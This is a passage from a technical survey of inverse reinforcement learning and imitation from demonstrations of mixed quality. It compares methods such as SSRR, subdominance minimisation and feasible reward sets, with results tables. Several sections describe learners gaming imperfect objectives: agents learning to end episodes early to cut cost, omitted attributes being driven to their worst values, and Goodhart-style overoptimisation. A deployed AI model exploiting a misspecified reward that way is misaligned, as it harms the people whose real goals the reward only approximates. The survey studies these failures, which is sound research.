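### Separating the two improvements

SSRR changes both the loss and the source of the noisy trajectories. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues trained each method on each kind of data and measured the correlation between learned and true returns.

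| Task | D-REX, noisy clone | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, noisy clone | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | −0.050 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, the better data account for most of the improvement, since D-REX also reaches 0.880 with them. On Ant, neither change does much good by itself, but together they raise the correlation to 0.970. (The paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 on Hopper, which is its result with data from ordinary AIRL.)

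Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, about twice as much as those trained with D-REX. The best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For both methods, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and chose the one that correlated best with the true reward. A real user could not do this, because they would not have the true reward.

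They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's and dropped more sharply, a sign of stronger spin. The arm succeeded on 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% when trained with AIRL.

SSRR measures deterioration with a reward learned from the same poor demonstrations. It can smooth that reward's errors, but it has no independent way to detect a reversed preference. Given the uneven mix at the junction, AIRL would learn a reward that favours Right. Adding noise would make Left more common, which would lower the score under that reward, so the final reward would also favour Right.

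### Alternatives to random noise

Chen and colleagues later identified two further weaknesses of noise. First, its effect depends on timing, since random actions do little damage while a robot is idle. Second, behaviour can be worse than random. A simulated cheetah that acts randomly stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards does worse, but noise never produces an example of running backwards.

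Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) replaced noise with deliberately handicapped learners in their follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*. They trained several AIRL policies with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on network weights, and assumed that a greater handicap means worse behaviour. With the weight penalty, the final policy earned 8,022 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,853 from noise. On Ant, all three versions earned about 950, less than the best demonstration's 1,559 and the 3,944 from noise. The comparison with noise is rough because the noise results match those in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations.

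The assumed order also failed in at least one case. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. A handicap that someone expects to hurt performance may not do so, and this is hard to notice without the true reward.

Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, keep D-REX's ranking loss but correct it for how much the noise levels differ. They also derive a condition for outperforming the demonstrators that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Their model assumes that demonstrators misjudge each action's value by a random amount and then pick the action that seems best. With their error distribution, this produces a soft-optimal policy, so like maximum-entropy IRL, the model cannot account for demonstrator B.

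## Outperforming demonstrators on known costs

Sometimes a designer knows which measurable quantities are bad but not how much each one matters. If one trajectory has less of every such quantity than another, it is better, so nobody has to rank the two. The learner can then try to improve on the demonstrations in every quantity.

### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, started from a weakness of feature matching, which makes the learner do almost as well as the demonstrator, but also almost as badly. They turned the problem into a game between two players. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights of the costs, which can't be negative and have to add up to 1. The value of the game is

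*v** = max over policies, min over weights of Σₖ *w*ₖ · (demonstrator's cost *k* − learner's cost *k*),

where each cost is an expected discounted total. With pooled demonstrations, the demonstrator's cost is the pool's average. The opponent represents the designer's ignorance of the true weights. It always does best by putting all the weight on the cost where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

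The value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner then knows the weights and can pick the best policy for them, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The value is positive whenever some policy or random mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every cost.

Suppose travel time is the only cost at the junction. The left-hand road takes 2 minutes, the right-hand road takes 10, and each extra minute lowers the reward by 1. The average trip takes 5.2 minutes in the even mix and 6.64 in the uneven one. With only one cost to weight, the opponent has no choice, so the learner always goes Left, as it would without any demonstrations. It earns 10 in both cases, beating the average demonstration by 3.2 in the even mix and by 4.64 in the uneven one.

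The demonstrations start to matter when costs conflict. Suppose the left-hand road also charges a toll of 4, so the even mix pays 2.4 on average. A learner that goes Left on more than 60% of trips saves time but pays more in tolls, and one that goes Left less often does the reverse. The opponent can put all the weight on whichever cost got worse, so the learner's safest choice is to copy the mix, and *v** is zero. A third road that takes 4 minutes and charges 1.2 would beat the average by 1.2 on both costs, so the learner would take it.

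Syed and Schapire find the solution with an algorithm that starts with equal weights on the costs. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then reduces the weights, with the largest reductions for the costs on which this policy most outperforms the demonstrator. As in Abbeel and Ng's projection loop, the final learner is a random mixture of the policies found. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of costs.

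The improvement depends on knowing the sign of each cost. If the designer isn't sure whether a quantity is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend listing it twice, once with each sign, so that the opponent can penalize a change in either direction. If the designer does this for every quantity, the game's value is always zero and the learner mimics the demonstrator.

They tested the method in a small driving simulator with three features, which recorded speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored other cars. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

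| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner trained on the fast driver still crashed, whereas the one trained without demonstrations did not. Nobody can beat the fast driver on speed, so the opponent can hold the learner's lead to zero by putting all the weight on speed, and a learner that slowed down to avoid collisions would fall behind. The guarantee therefore makes the learner keep even a reckless demonstrator's priorities if the demonstrator is unbeatable on one cost.

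### Beating every demonstration

The demonstrators' average performance is a poor standard when quality varies widely. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that a learner can beat the average by improving on the bad demonstrations while doing worse than the good ones.

| | Minutes | Units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
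| Skilled driver | 10 | 10 |
| Poor driver | 30 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 11 |
| Fast route | 9 | 9 |
| Economical route | 16 | 7 |

Compared with the skilled driver alone, the fast route saves 1 minute and 1 unit of fuel, so the learner in Syed and Schapire's game takes it. Adding the poor driver raises the demonstrators' average time and fuel use. Compared with that average, the fast route saves 11 minutes and 2 units of fuel, and the economical route saves 4 of each. The learner switches to the economical route because its smallest saving is 4 rather than 2, and ends up 6 minutes slower than the skilled driver.

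Ziebart and colleagues instead compare the learner with each demonstration separately. The aim is Pareto dominance, which means having no more of any cost than the demonstration. A trajectory that achieves this is at least as good under all nonnegative weights, even if every demonstrator has different ones. No single trajectory may dominate all the demonstrations, so the method minimises a measure of how far the learner falls short, called subdominance. For cost *k* it is

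max(0, 1 + αₖ · (learner's cost *k* − demonstration's cost *k*)),

which the method adds up over the costs and averages over the demonstrations. It reaches zero when the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of 1/αₖ. The margin leaves room for demonstrations that are slightly better than those in the data.

With α = 1 for both costs, the fast route has a subdominance of zero against both drivers. The economical route also has zero against the poor driver, but 7 against the skilled one because it takes 6 minutes longer. The learner therefore takes the fast route, with or without the poor driver in the pool. The result would be the same whether the poor driver took 30 minutes or 300, because the subdominance stays at zero once the learner beats a demonstration by the margin. Only the demonstrations it has not beaten by the margin, called support demonstrations, influence the result.

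At the junction, with travel time as the cost and a margin of one minute, Left has an average subdominance of 0.6 in the even mix, compared with 5.8 for Right. In the uneven mix, the values are 0.42 for Left and 4.36 for Right. The learner goes Left in both cases.

A poor demonstration has no effect on the learner's choice only if it is easy to beat on every cost. Suppose some drivers go slowly, taking an hour and using 2 units of fuel. The learner can't match their fuel use on either route, but the economical route comes closer. With the margins fixed as above, adding four such drivers would make the economical route the better choice.

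In the full method, a planner finds the best trajectory for the current cost weights. The algorithm then raises the weights of costs on which the trajectory has not cleared the margin and adjusts each α. The share of support demonstrations gives a guarantee for new data. If 20 of 100 demonstrations are support demonstrations, the learner will on average dominate at least 80% of new ones.

### Moving a cursor

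Most earlier tests with demonstrations of varying quality used computer-generated data. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 20 people each moving a cursor to 300 circular targets, and trained on 200 of these tasks. The six costs were the squared position, velocity and acceleration along the line to the target and at right angles to it, summed over time.

On the other 100 tasks, the learner dominated 78% of the human trajectories, compared with 50% for maximum-entropy IRL. Removing the slowest training trajectories raised maximum-entropy IRL's figure to at most 72%. The result is clear, but subdominance minimisation trains for domination. The remaining 22% of human trajectories were better on at least one cost, though not necessarily overall.

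As the researchers removed more slow trajectories from the training data, the subdominance learner got worse. Once they had removed 70% or more, maximum-entropy IRL outperformed it, unless they also removed slow trajectories from the test data. Some slow movements were therefore not easy to beat, probably because they score well on squared velocity, as the crawling drivers do on fuel.

### Acceptable rather than optimal

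*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extended subdominance to tasks too complex for exact planning. It draws on Herbert Simon's theory that people facing a hard decision satisfice, meaning they settle for something acceptable. A novice may be satisfied with any moon landing that doesn't crash, even a slow and jerky one. What counts as acceptable can vary between people, and can change for one person with practice or fatigue. If the demonstrator cares only about the listed costs, a learner that dominates a demonstration also meets whatever standard that demonstration met, so the learner doesn't have to infer the standard.

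MinSubFI runs the current policy, adds up its costs and compares them with those of each demonstration. It then trains the policy with PPO, using the negative of the subdominance as the reward. One version compares short snippets instead of whole trajectories, so the policy can still learn from a good stretch within a poor demonstration.

The researchers collected 100 demonstrations from a suboptimal PPO policy for each of five simulated tasks, and 100 games of Lunar Lander played by non-experts with a game controller. The table gives mean true returns. One column shows T-REX with its reward restricted to a weighted sum of the same costs.

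| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | T-REX | T-REX with costs | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 200 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 256 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 601 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,595 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 489 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human | 173 | −254 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

MinSubFI was the only one of these methods to beat the average demonstration in every row of the table, although it was not always the best. On the human data, it beat the average player only slightly, and the best human game scored 303. The result also depended on the version, and the table shows the main one, which trains on whole trajectories from its own policy. On the human data, the snippet versions scored 6 and −76, and a version trained only on the recordings scored −25. Almost everything failed on this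 dataset, including behaviour cloning, which scored −75.

Shah and colleagues then varied the quality of the simulated demonstrations. They sorted them by true return, kept only the best or worst 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%, and retrained. On Cartpole, both MinSubFI and T-REX continued to beat the best remaining demonstration as quality fell. On the other tasks, MinSubFI tended to hold up better than T-REX and AIRL, except on HalfCheetah, where T-REX did exceptionally well. Varying demonstration quality is the right test, but the list of costs still contains information about good behaviour after the good demonstrations are removed.

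The researchers also measured how often each learner dominated an unseen demonstration, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. MinSubFI's ratio was between 1.03 and 2.64 on the simulated tasks, while T-REX's was close to zero. On Cartpole, for example, T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators did. GAIL's ratio on Hopper was 6.40, yet its return there was lower than that of the average demonstration, so a learner can beat demonstrators on the listed costs without doing the task well.

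### How much of the reward is in the list?

Choosing the costs partly specifies the reward, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Shah and colleagues avoided using the true reward, but they chose quantities that lead an agent to complete the task when it minimises them. For Lunar Lander these were the squares of the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation. When T-REX used the costs, its return rose from −171 to 195 on Lunar Lander and almost doubled on Hopper, so some of MinSubFI's advantage over ordinary T-REX probably comes from the costs. They can't explain all of it, since T-REX still failed on Walker with them.

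The designer does not have to choose the weights, which is often the hardest part. Shah and colleagues also tried learning three costs from labels that marked demonstrations as acceptable or unacceptable. This version scored 2,592 on Walker, more than any other method, but −269 on simulated Lunar Lander.

A list of costs can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In an example from Shah and colleagues, each step has a cost of 10 until the agent succeeds. A demonstrator who succeeds after four steps has a total cost of 40. A learner that succeeds after six has a total cost of 60, but one that fails after three has a total of only 30, so failing early gives the lowest cost. Learners that started from a random policy learned to end episodes early. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for each missing step up to a set length, which again requires the designer to know something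 about the task.

### When a relevant cost is missing

Suppose the designer of the junction lists distance but forgets time, and the right-hand road is shorter but slower. The learner always goes Right and earns 2, including when it learns from the even mix, where most drivers went Left. A clone would have earned 6.8. The drivers' choices contained evidence about time, but the game and subdominance both compare trajectories only on the listed costs.

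Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world and limited resources force trade-offs between them. They prove that if an agent optimises only some of the attributes and settles on a final state, the others all end at their lowest possible values. If one of them were higher, the agent could give up a little of it to improve an attribute it optimises. Under further conditions, including that the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the person's utility ends up below any given level.

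Leaving something out can be less harmful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that treats three rooms as equally worth cleaning. If their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, this simplification never reverses a preference. If the last value is 3, the robot prefers cleaning the first two rooms to cleaning the third, although the third is worth more than both together.

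Matching only the listed features has a similar problem. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can detect only the middle cell. A teacher who goes to the right-hand end and stays near it produces the same visible features as a policy that goes to the left-hand end, so the learner may do the opposite of what the teacher showed. If the learner matches everything it can see,

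difference in return ≤ ρ · ‖μ_demonstrator − μ_learner‖,

where μ contains all the feature expectations, including the hidden ones, and ρ measures how much of the true reward depends on what the learner can't see. For example, if the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner sees only the first feature, ρ is 0.6.

Exact density matching over full states and actions makes the distance in this bound zero. A learner that minimises the listed costs may move far from the demonstrations, so an omitted cost can increase more. Stopping the optimisation early can limit this increase. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond some point lowers the true return.

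Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by revising the objective as the situation changes. Recent robotics work tries to identify which costs need attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, treats them as poorly specified, and asks people for new demonstrations that address them. In a pool of mixed quality, though, a feature may vary only because some demonstrators are less skilled. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection with targeted preference questions, but assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features. Neither approach would detect a cost that is missing from the list.

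## How far imperfect demonstrators pin down the reward

A designer who lists the relevant penalties rules out most reward functions. Without such a list, the learner has only the demonstrators' behaviour to go on. Even perfect behaviour fits many reward functions, and imperfect behaviour fits more because the learner also doesn't know which choices were mistakes.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

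Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other.

One change is scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Rewards of 20 and 4 at the junction would lead to the same choices as 10 and 2.

Another is potential-based shaping, which adds the γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) term that AIRL tries to separate from the true reward. Along a trajectory, the additions come to

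(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ·(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything after the first state cancels. All trajectories from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The remaining change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an outcome never happens, its reward can be anything. Suppose a bridge stays closed throughout the recordings. Crossing it could be worth −100 or +100 without affecting anyone's behaviour, but the difference matters once the bridge opens. Skalse and Abate conclude that no standard IRL model guarantees the right optimal policy after the dynamics change, even if the model describes the demonstrator perfectly.

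An optimal demonstrator's behavior does not reveal the full ranking of policies. If the demonstrator could visit a state but never does, its behavior puts only an upper bound on that state's reward.

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe it with a formula from earlier work by Metelli and colleagues:

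*r*(*s*,*a*) = *V*(*s*) − γ·Σ P(*s′*|*s*,*a*)·*V*(*s′*) − ζ(*s*,*a*).

Here *V* assigns a number to each state, and ζ is nonnegative and zero for the actions the demonstrator takes. The terms with *V* are a form of shaping. The last term is the return the demonstrator would lose by taking action *a* once. A reward is feasible if some choice of *V* and ζ produces it and it stays within any cap on its size. Setting ζ to zero everywhere is always allowed and makes all actions equally good.

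### Separating preferences from mistakes

The definition of the feasible set assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They represent a person as a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if together they produce it.

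For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. More demonstrations would not help, because this is true even when the observer knows the policy completely.

An observer might respond by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they give three trivial explanations that are nearly as short as possible.

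- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running any compatible planner on its reward produces the policy. In a programming language where the conversions are short, a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the trivial explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible explanation. A realistic explanation has to include much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is longer than the trivial ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

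Reversed preferences are a more serious problem for imitation learning. If an observer replaces the reward with its negative, and the planner with one that treats every reward as its negative, the two reversals cancel. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour in every environment and is only slightly longer. At the junction, B may prefer Right and usually choose it, or prefer Left and usually choose wrongly.

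A learner that copies the demonstrator does not have to choose among the compatible explanations, because they all reproduce the recorded policy. The choice matters when the learner tries to optimise the reward better than the demonstrator did, which is how reward learning can outperform the demonstrator. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner follows, there is a reward under which that policy's shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

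Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

### When the model of rationality is wrong

Every IRL method assumes some model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The most common models assume that the demonstrator is optimal, maximises reward plus entropy, or is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β·*Q*(*s*,*a*)), where *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses uniformly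 at random.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in these models are harmless when the learner has unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the order is ambiguous even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the most common in every state | A wrong value of β |
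| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the widest range of demonstrators. It finds the right optimal policies under the same condition that a greedy clone needs to succeed. Of the two mixes, only the even one meets this condition. In longer tasks the condition has to hold in every state, which is hard to meet with pooled data because poor drivers can supply most of the data in some states, such as on the hard shoulder.

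None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward of 1.5 five steps away, because the delayed reward is worth only 0.89 to them. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that the delayed reward is at most 1.05.

These results cover only whether the learned reward gives exactly the right optimal policies or ordering of policies, not how large any error is. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between the learned and true rewards, after removing differences due to scale, shaping and redistribution of reward between outcomes. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator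 can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

At the junction, the Boltzmann model favours Left if the driver turns Left 51% of the time, and Right if the driver turns Left 49% of the time. This difference of two percentage points in behaviour moves the learned reward by 1, the maximum distance.

Skalse and Abate mainly want to find out what people want, but they note that an imitation learner doesn't need the demonstrator's true reward as long as the learned one helps it do the task. A reward with some preferences in the wrong order can therefore be good enough if the policy that maximizes it does the task well.

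### Adding the missing assumption

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to allow mistakes but limit their form. Suppose drivers A and B share one reward, but each has their own rationality level βᵢ ≥ 0. If *g* is the reward for Left minus the reward for Right, driver *i* turns Left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βᵢ·*g*)).

At the junction, this is equivalent to the simplified version of VILD, because a driver whose β isn't negative takes the worse turn at most half the time. The table gives the average loss per trip, with and without the limit on β. The loss is the negative log of the probability the fitted model assigns to the recorded turn.

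| Assumption | Even mix | Uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better, β not negative | 0.509 | 0.620 |
| Right is better, β not negative | 0.652 | 0.627 |
| Either turn is better, β may be negative | 0.468 | 0.554 |

With the limit, knowing who drove each trip is enough to recover the right order in both mixes.

The margin in the uneven mix is so small that, with 20 trips from A and 80 from B, chance variation would make the learner choose Right about 42% of the time. With 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the learner would still choose Right about 4% of the time.

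The result also depends on ruling out systematic error. If the model allows a negative β, meaning that a driver tends to choose the worse turn, it fits both drivers perfectly whichever turn it assumes is better, so the two explanations have the same loss. This is the reversal of preferences that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Other models allow for specific systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on inferring a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This succeeds only if the model includes the person's actual bias.

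A learner can also study a demonstrator's errors in tasks where it knows the reward. Suppose B has driven through many other junctions where the learner knows the better road, and has taken the worse one 70% of the time. The learner could then treat B's preference for Right at the new junction as evidence for Left. This works only if B's errors at the other junctions carry over to the new one. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt to learn the planner promising. That attempt starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

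The learner can also use evidence other than behaviour. If a judge says that A's average return is at least 1 point higher than B's, then (0.9 − 0.3)·*g* ≥ 1, so *g* is at least 1.67 and Left is better. The learner must assume that the judge is right, which may be easier to accept than an assumption about how the drivers make mistakes.

### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

Poiani and colleagues assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows how far each of the others can fall short. Their example is a racing team that can record professionals, test drivers and young talents. Let ξᵢ be the most that demonstrator *i*'s return can fall below the optimal one, from any starting state. Each additional demonstrator then limits the losses ζ in the formula for the feasible set:

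Σₛ (demonstrator *i*'s discounted visits to *s*) · Σₐ πᵢ(*a*|*s*)·ζ(*s*,*a*) ≤ ξᵢ.

The left side is the total return that the demonstrator loses through actions the optimal demonstrator would not take.

Suppose a third driver, C, is optimal and always turns Left. C's trips show that Right is no better than Left, but not how much worse it is. B's return is 5.6 below the optimal 10. If the learner knows that B falls short by at most 5.6, then 0.7·ζ ≤ 5.6, so Right is at most 8 points worse. If a toll of 10 is later added to the left-hand road, the learner can work out that Right is now the better choice, which it couldn't do from C's trips alone.

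A weaker demonstrator is most informative when they act very differently from the optimal one but lose little reward by doing so. A weaker demonstrator adds nothing if they act identically to the optimal one, or if the limit on how much reward they lose is so loose that any reward function would satisfy it. The rewards for actions that no demonstrator takes remain as uncertain as before.

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as much data as estimating the set for the optimal demonstrator alone. It can take much more when the weaker demonstrators act randomly, because their rarer actions take many observations to estimate. The analysis assumes that the learner can choose any state and see what every demonstrator would do there, which ordinary recordings don't allow. Poiani and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

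### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require any demonstrator to be optimal. The method needs recordings of each demonstrator *k* and a limit εₖ on how far that demonstrator's return falls below the optimal return. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within their limit. The limits are linear constraints on the reward, so a linear program can search the set of feasible rewards. The central assumption is that the limits are correct and don't exclude the true reward.

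At the junction, A's limit is 0.8 and B's is 5.6. If Left is better by *g*, A falls short by 0.1·*g* and B by 0.7·*g*, so both limits give *g* ≤ 8. If Right is better by *h*, A falls short by 0.9·*h*, so *h* is at most 0.89. B's limit alone would allow *h* up to 18.7. The gap therefore lies between −0.89 and 8. The limits rule out Right being much better, mostly because of A's limit, but they don't show which turn is better.

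Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set if and only if the new demonstrator would exceed their suboptimality limit under at least one reward in the set.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short under any feasible reward. They prove two bounds on it. The first is

error ≤ ‖*d* − *d**‖₁ + ε,

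where *d* is the normalised occupancy measure of a demonstrator or a mixture of demonstrators, *d** is that of the optimal policy, and ε is the corresponding limit. The rewards are scaled to add up to 1. For A, the bound is 0.2 + 0.067 = 0.267, while the actual error on this scale is 0.074. This bound is useful only if someone, or some mixture, is close to optimal.

The second bound doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose that under some wrong reward, the truly optimal policy falls more than δ below the best possible return. If demonstrator *k* falls more than εₖ − δ below the truly optimal policy under the same reward, then *k* falls more than εₖ below the best return, which exceeds *k*'s limit and rules out that reward. If the demonstrators together rule out every such reward in this way, the error is at most δ.

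The theorem has demanding conditions. The limits must be nearly exact, and for every wrong reward, at least one demonstrator must score lower under that reward than the truly optimal policy does. The junction fails the second condition because, under any reward that favours Right, both A and B score higher than a driver who always goes Left. More drivers who make the same kind of mistake would not help, because the theorem is meant for demonstrators whose mistakes differ.

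Kim and colleagues tested demonstrators of this kind on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, each leading from one cell to another. A demonstrator who did not know a portal took the best route that ignored it. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

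| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because none of its 20 demonstrators was close to optimal, whereas the twentieth demonstrator in the first test knew every portal. However, the measure shows whether the learned reward favours the optimal policy, not how well a newly trained policy performs. A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero. Kim and colleagues also set every limit to 0.1, regardless of what the demonstrator knew, so the tests don't show how the method performs with carefully estimated limits.

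To avoid a constant reward, the method picks the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy, which is assumed to be much worse. With A and B as demonstrators and random driving as the baseline, the average demonstrator goes Left 60% of the time and the baseline 50%. The method therefore picks *g* = 8, and the learner goes Left. The number of trips each driver contributes does not affect this result.

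The number of drivers of each kind does affect the result. With one driver like A and four like B, the average is 42% Left, so the method picks *g* = −0.89 and the learner goes Right, earning 2. The baseline assumption fails in this case, as D-REX's did, because random driving earns more than the average demonstrator. When the limits don't determine the order, the majority can again determine it.

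Kim and colleagues also adapted the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a series of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of the five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The trained model scored the correct solution higher than one with at most one error in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

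They argue that existing methods can fail even when their first bound is small. In their example for maximum-entropy IRL, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and many others always take the worse one. The model fixes each demonstrator's β in advance at a positive value, so enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. The feasible set avoids this because the good demonstrator's tight limit applies no matter how many others there are. Their example for ranking methods is less convincing because it leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones.

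The feasible-set method depends on good limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Measuring that performance requires a way to judge behaviour without relying on the learned reward.

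## Mixed-quality data in robot learning

Running an unfinished policy on a physical robot is slow and can damage equipment, so robotics researchers often use offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Behaviour cloning is offline, whereas GAIL, T-REX and most of the other methods described so far run a policy during training. An offline learner can't try an action to see whether it works, so it depends more on what the recordings contain.

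### The robomimic study

Mandlekar and colleagues compared six offline methods on demonstrations from three sources. Their datasets and code are called robomimic. The five simulated tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang).

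One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The six operators of mixed skill recorded 300 demonstrations of every task except Tool Hang. For Lift and Can, the researchers also trained an RL program, saved copies of it at regular intervals and recorded 300 trajectories from each copy. The program could not learn the other tasks, even after substantial tuning.

Two of the methods were plain cloning and BC-RNN, which clones with a recurrent neural network that remembers recent observations. HBC, or hierarchical behavioural cloning, splits a task into subgoals. BCQ and CQL are offline RL methods, which use recorded rewards to estimate how good each action is. IRIS combines subgoals with such estimates. The reward depended only on whether the robot completed the task.

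The table gives success rates in percent, first with the single proficient operator's data and then with the mixed operators' data.

| Method | Can | Square | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 95 → 86 | 79 → 53 | 17 → 11 |
| BC-RNN | 100 → 100 | 84 → 78 | 71 → 65 |
| HBC | 100 → 91 | 83 → 61 | 49 → 14 |
| IRIS | 100 → 93 | 79 → 53 | 41 → 11 |
| BCQ | 89 → 63 | 50 → 14 | 7 → 3 |
| CQL | 38 → 22 | 5 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

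BCQ lost the most points on Can and Square, and HBC lost the most on Transport. BC-RNN never lost more than 6 points. The mixed datasets were larger, so a shortage of data can't explain the losses. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute them to poorer demonstrations and to differences in how people did the task. This comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

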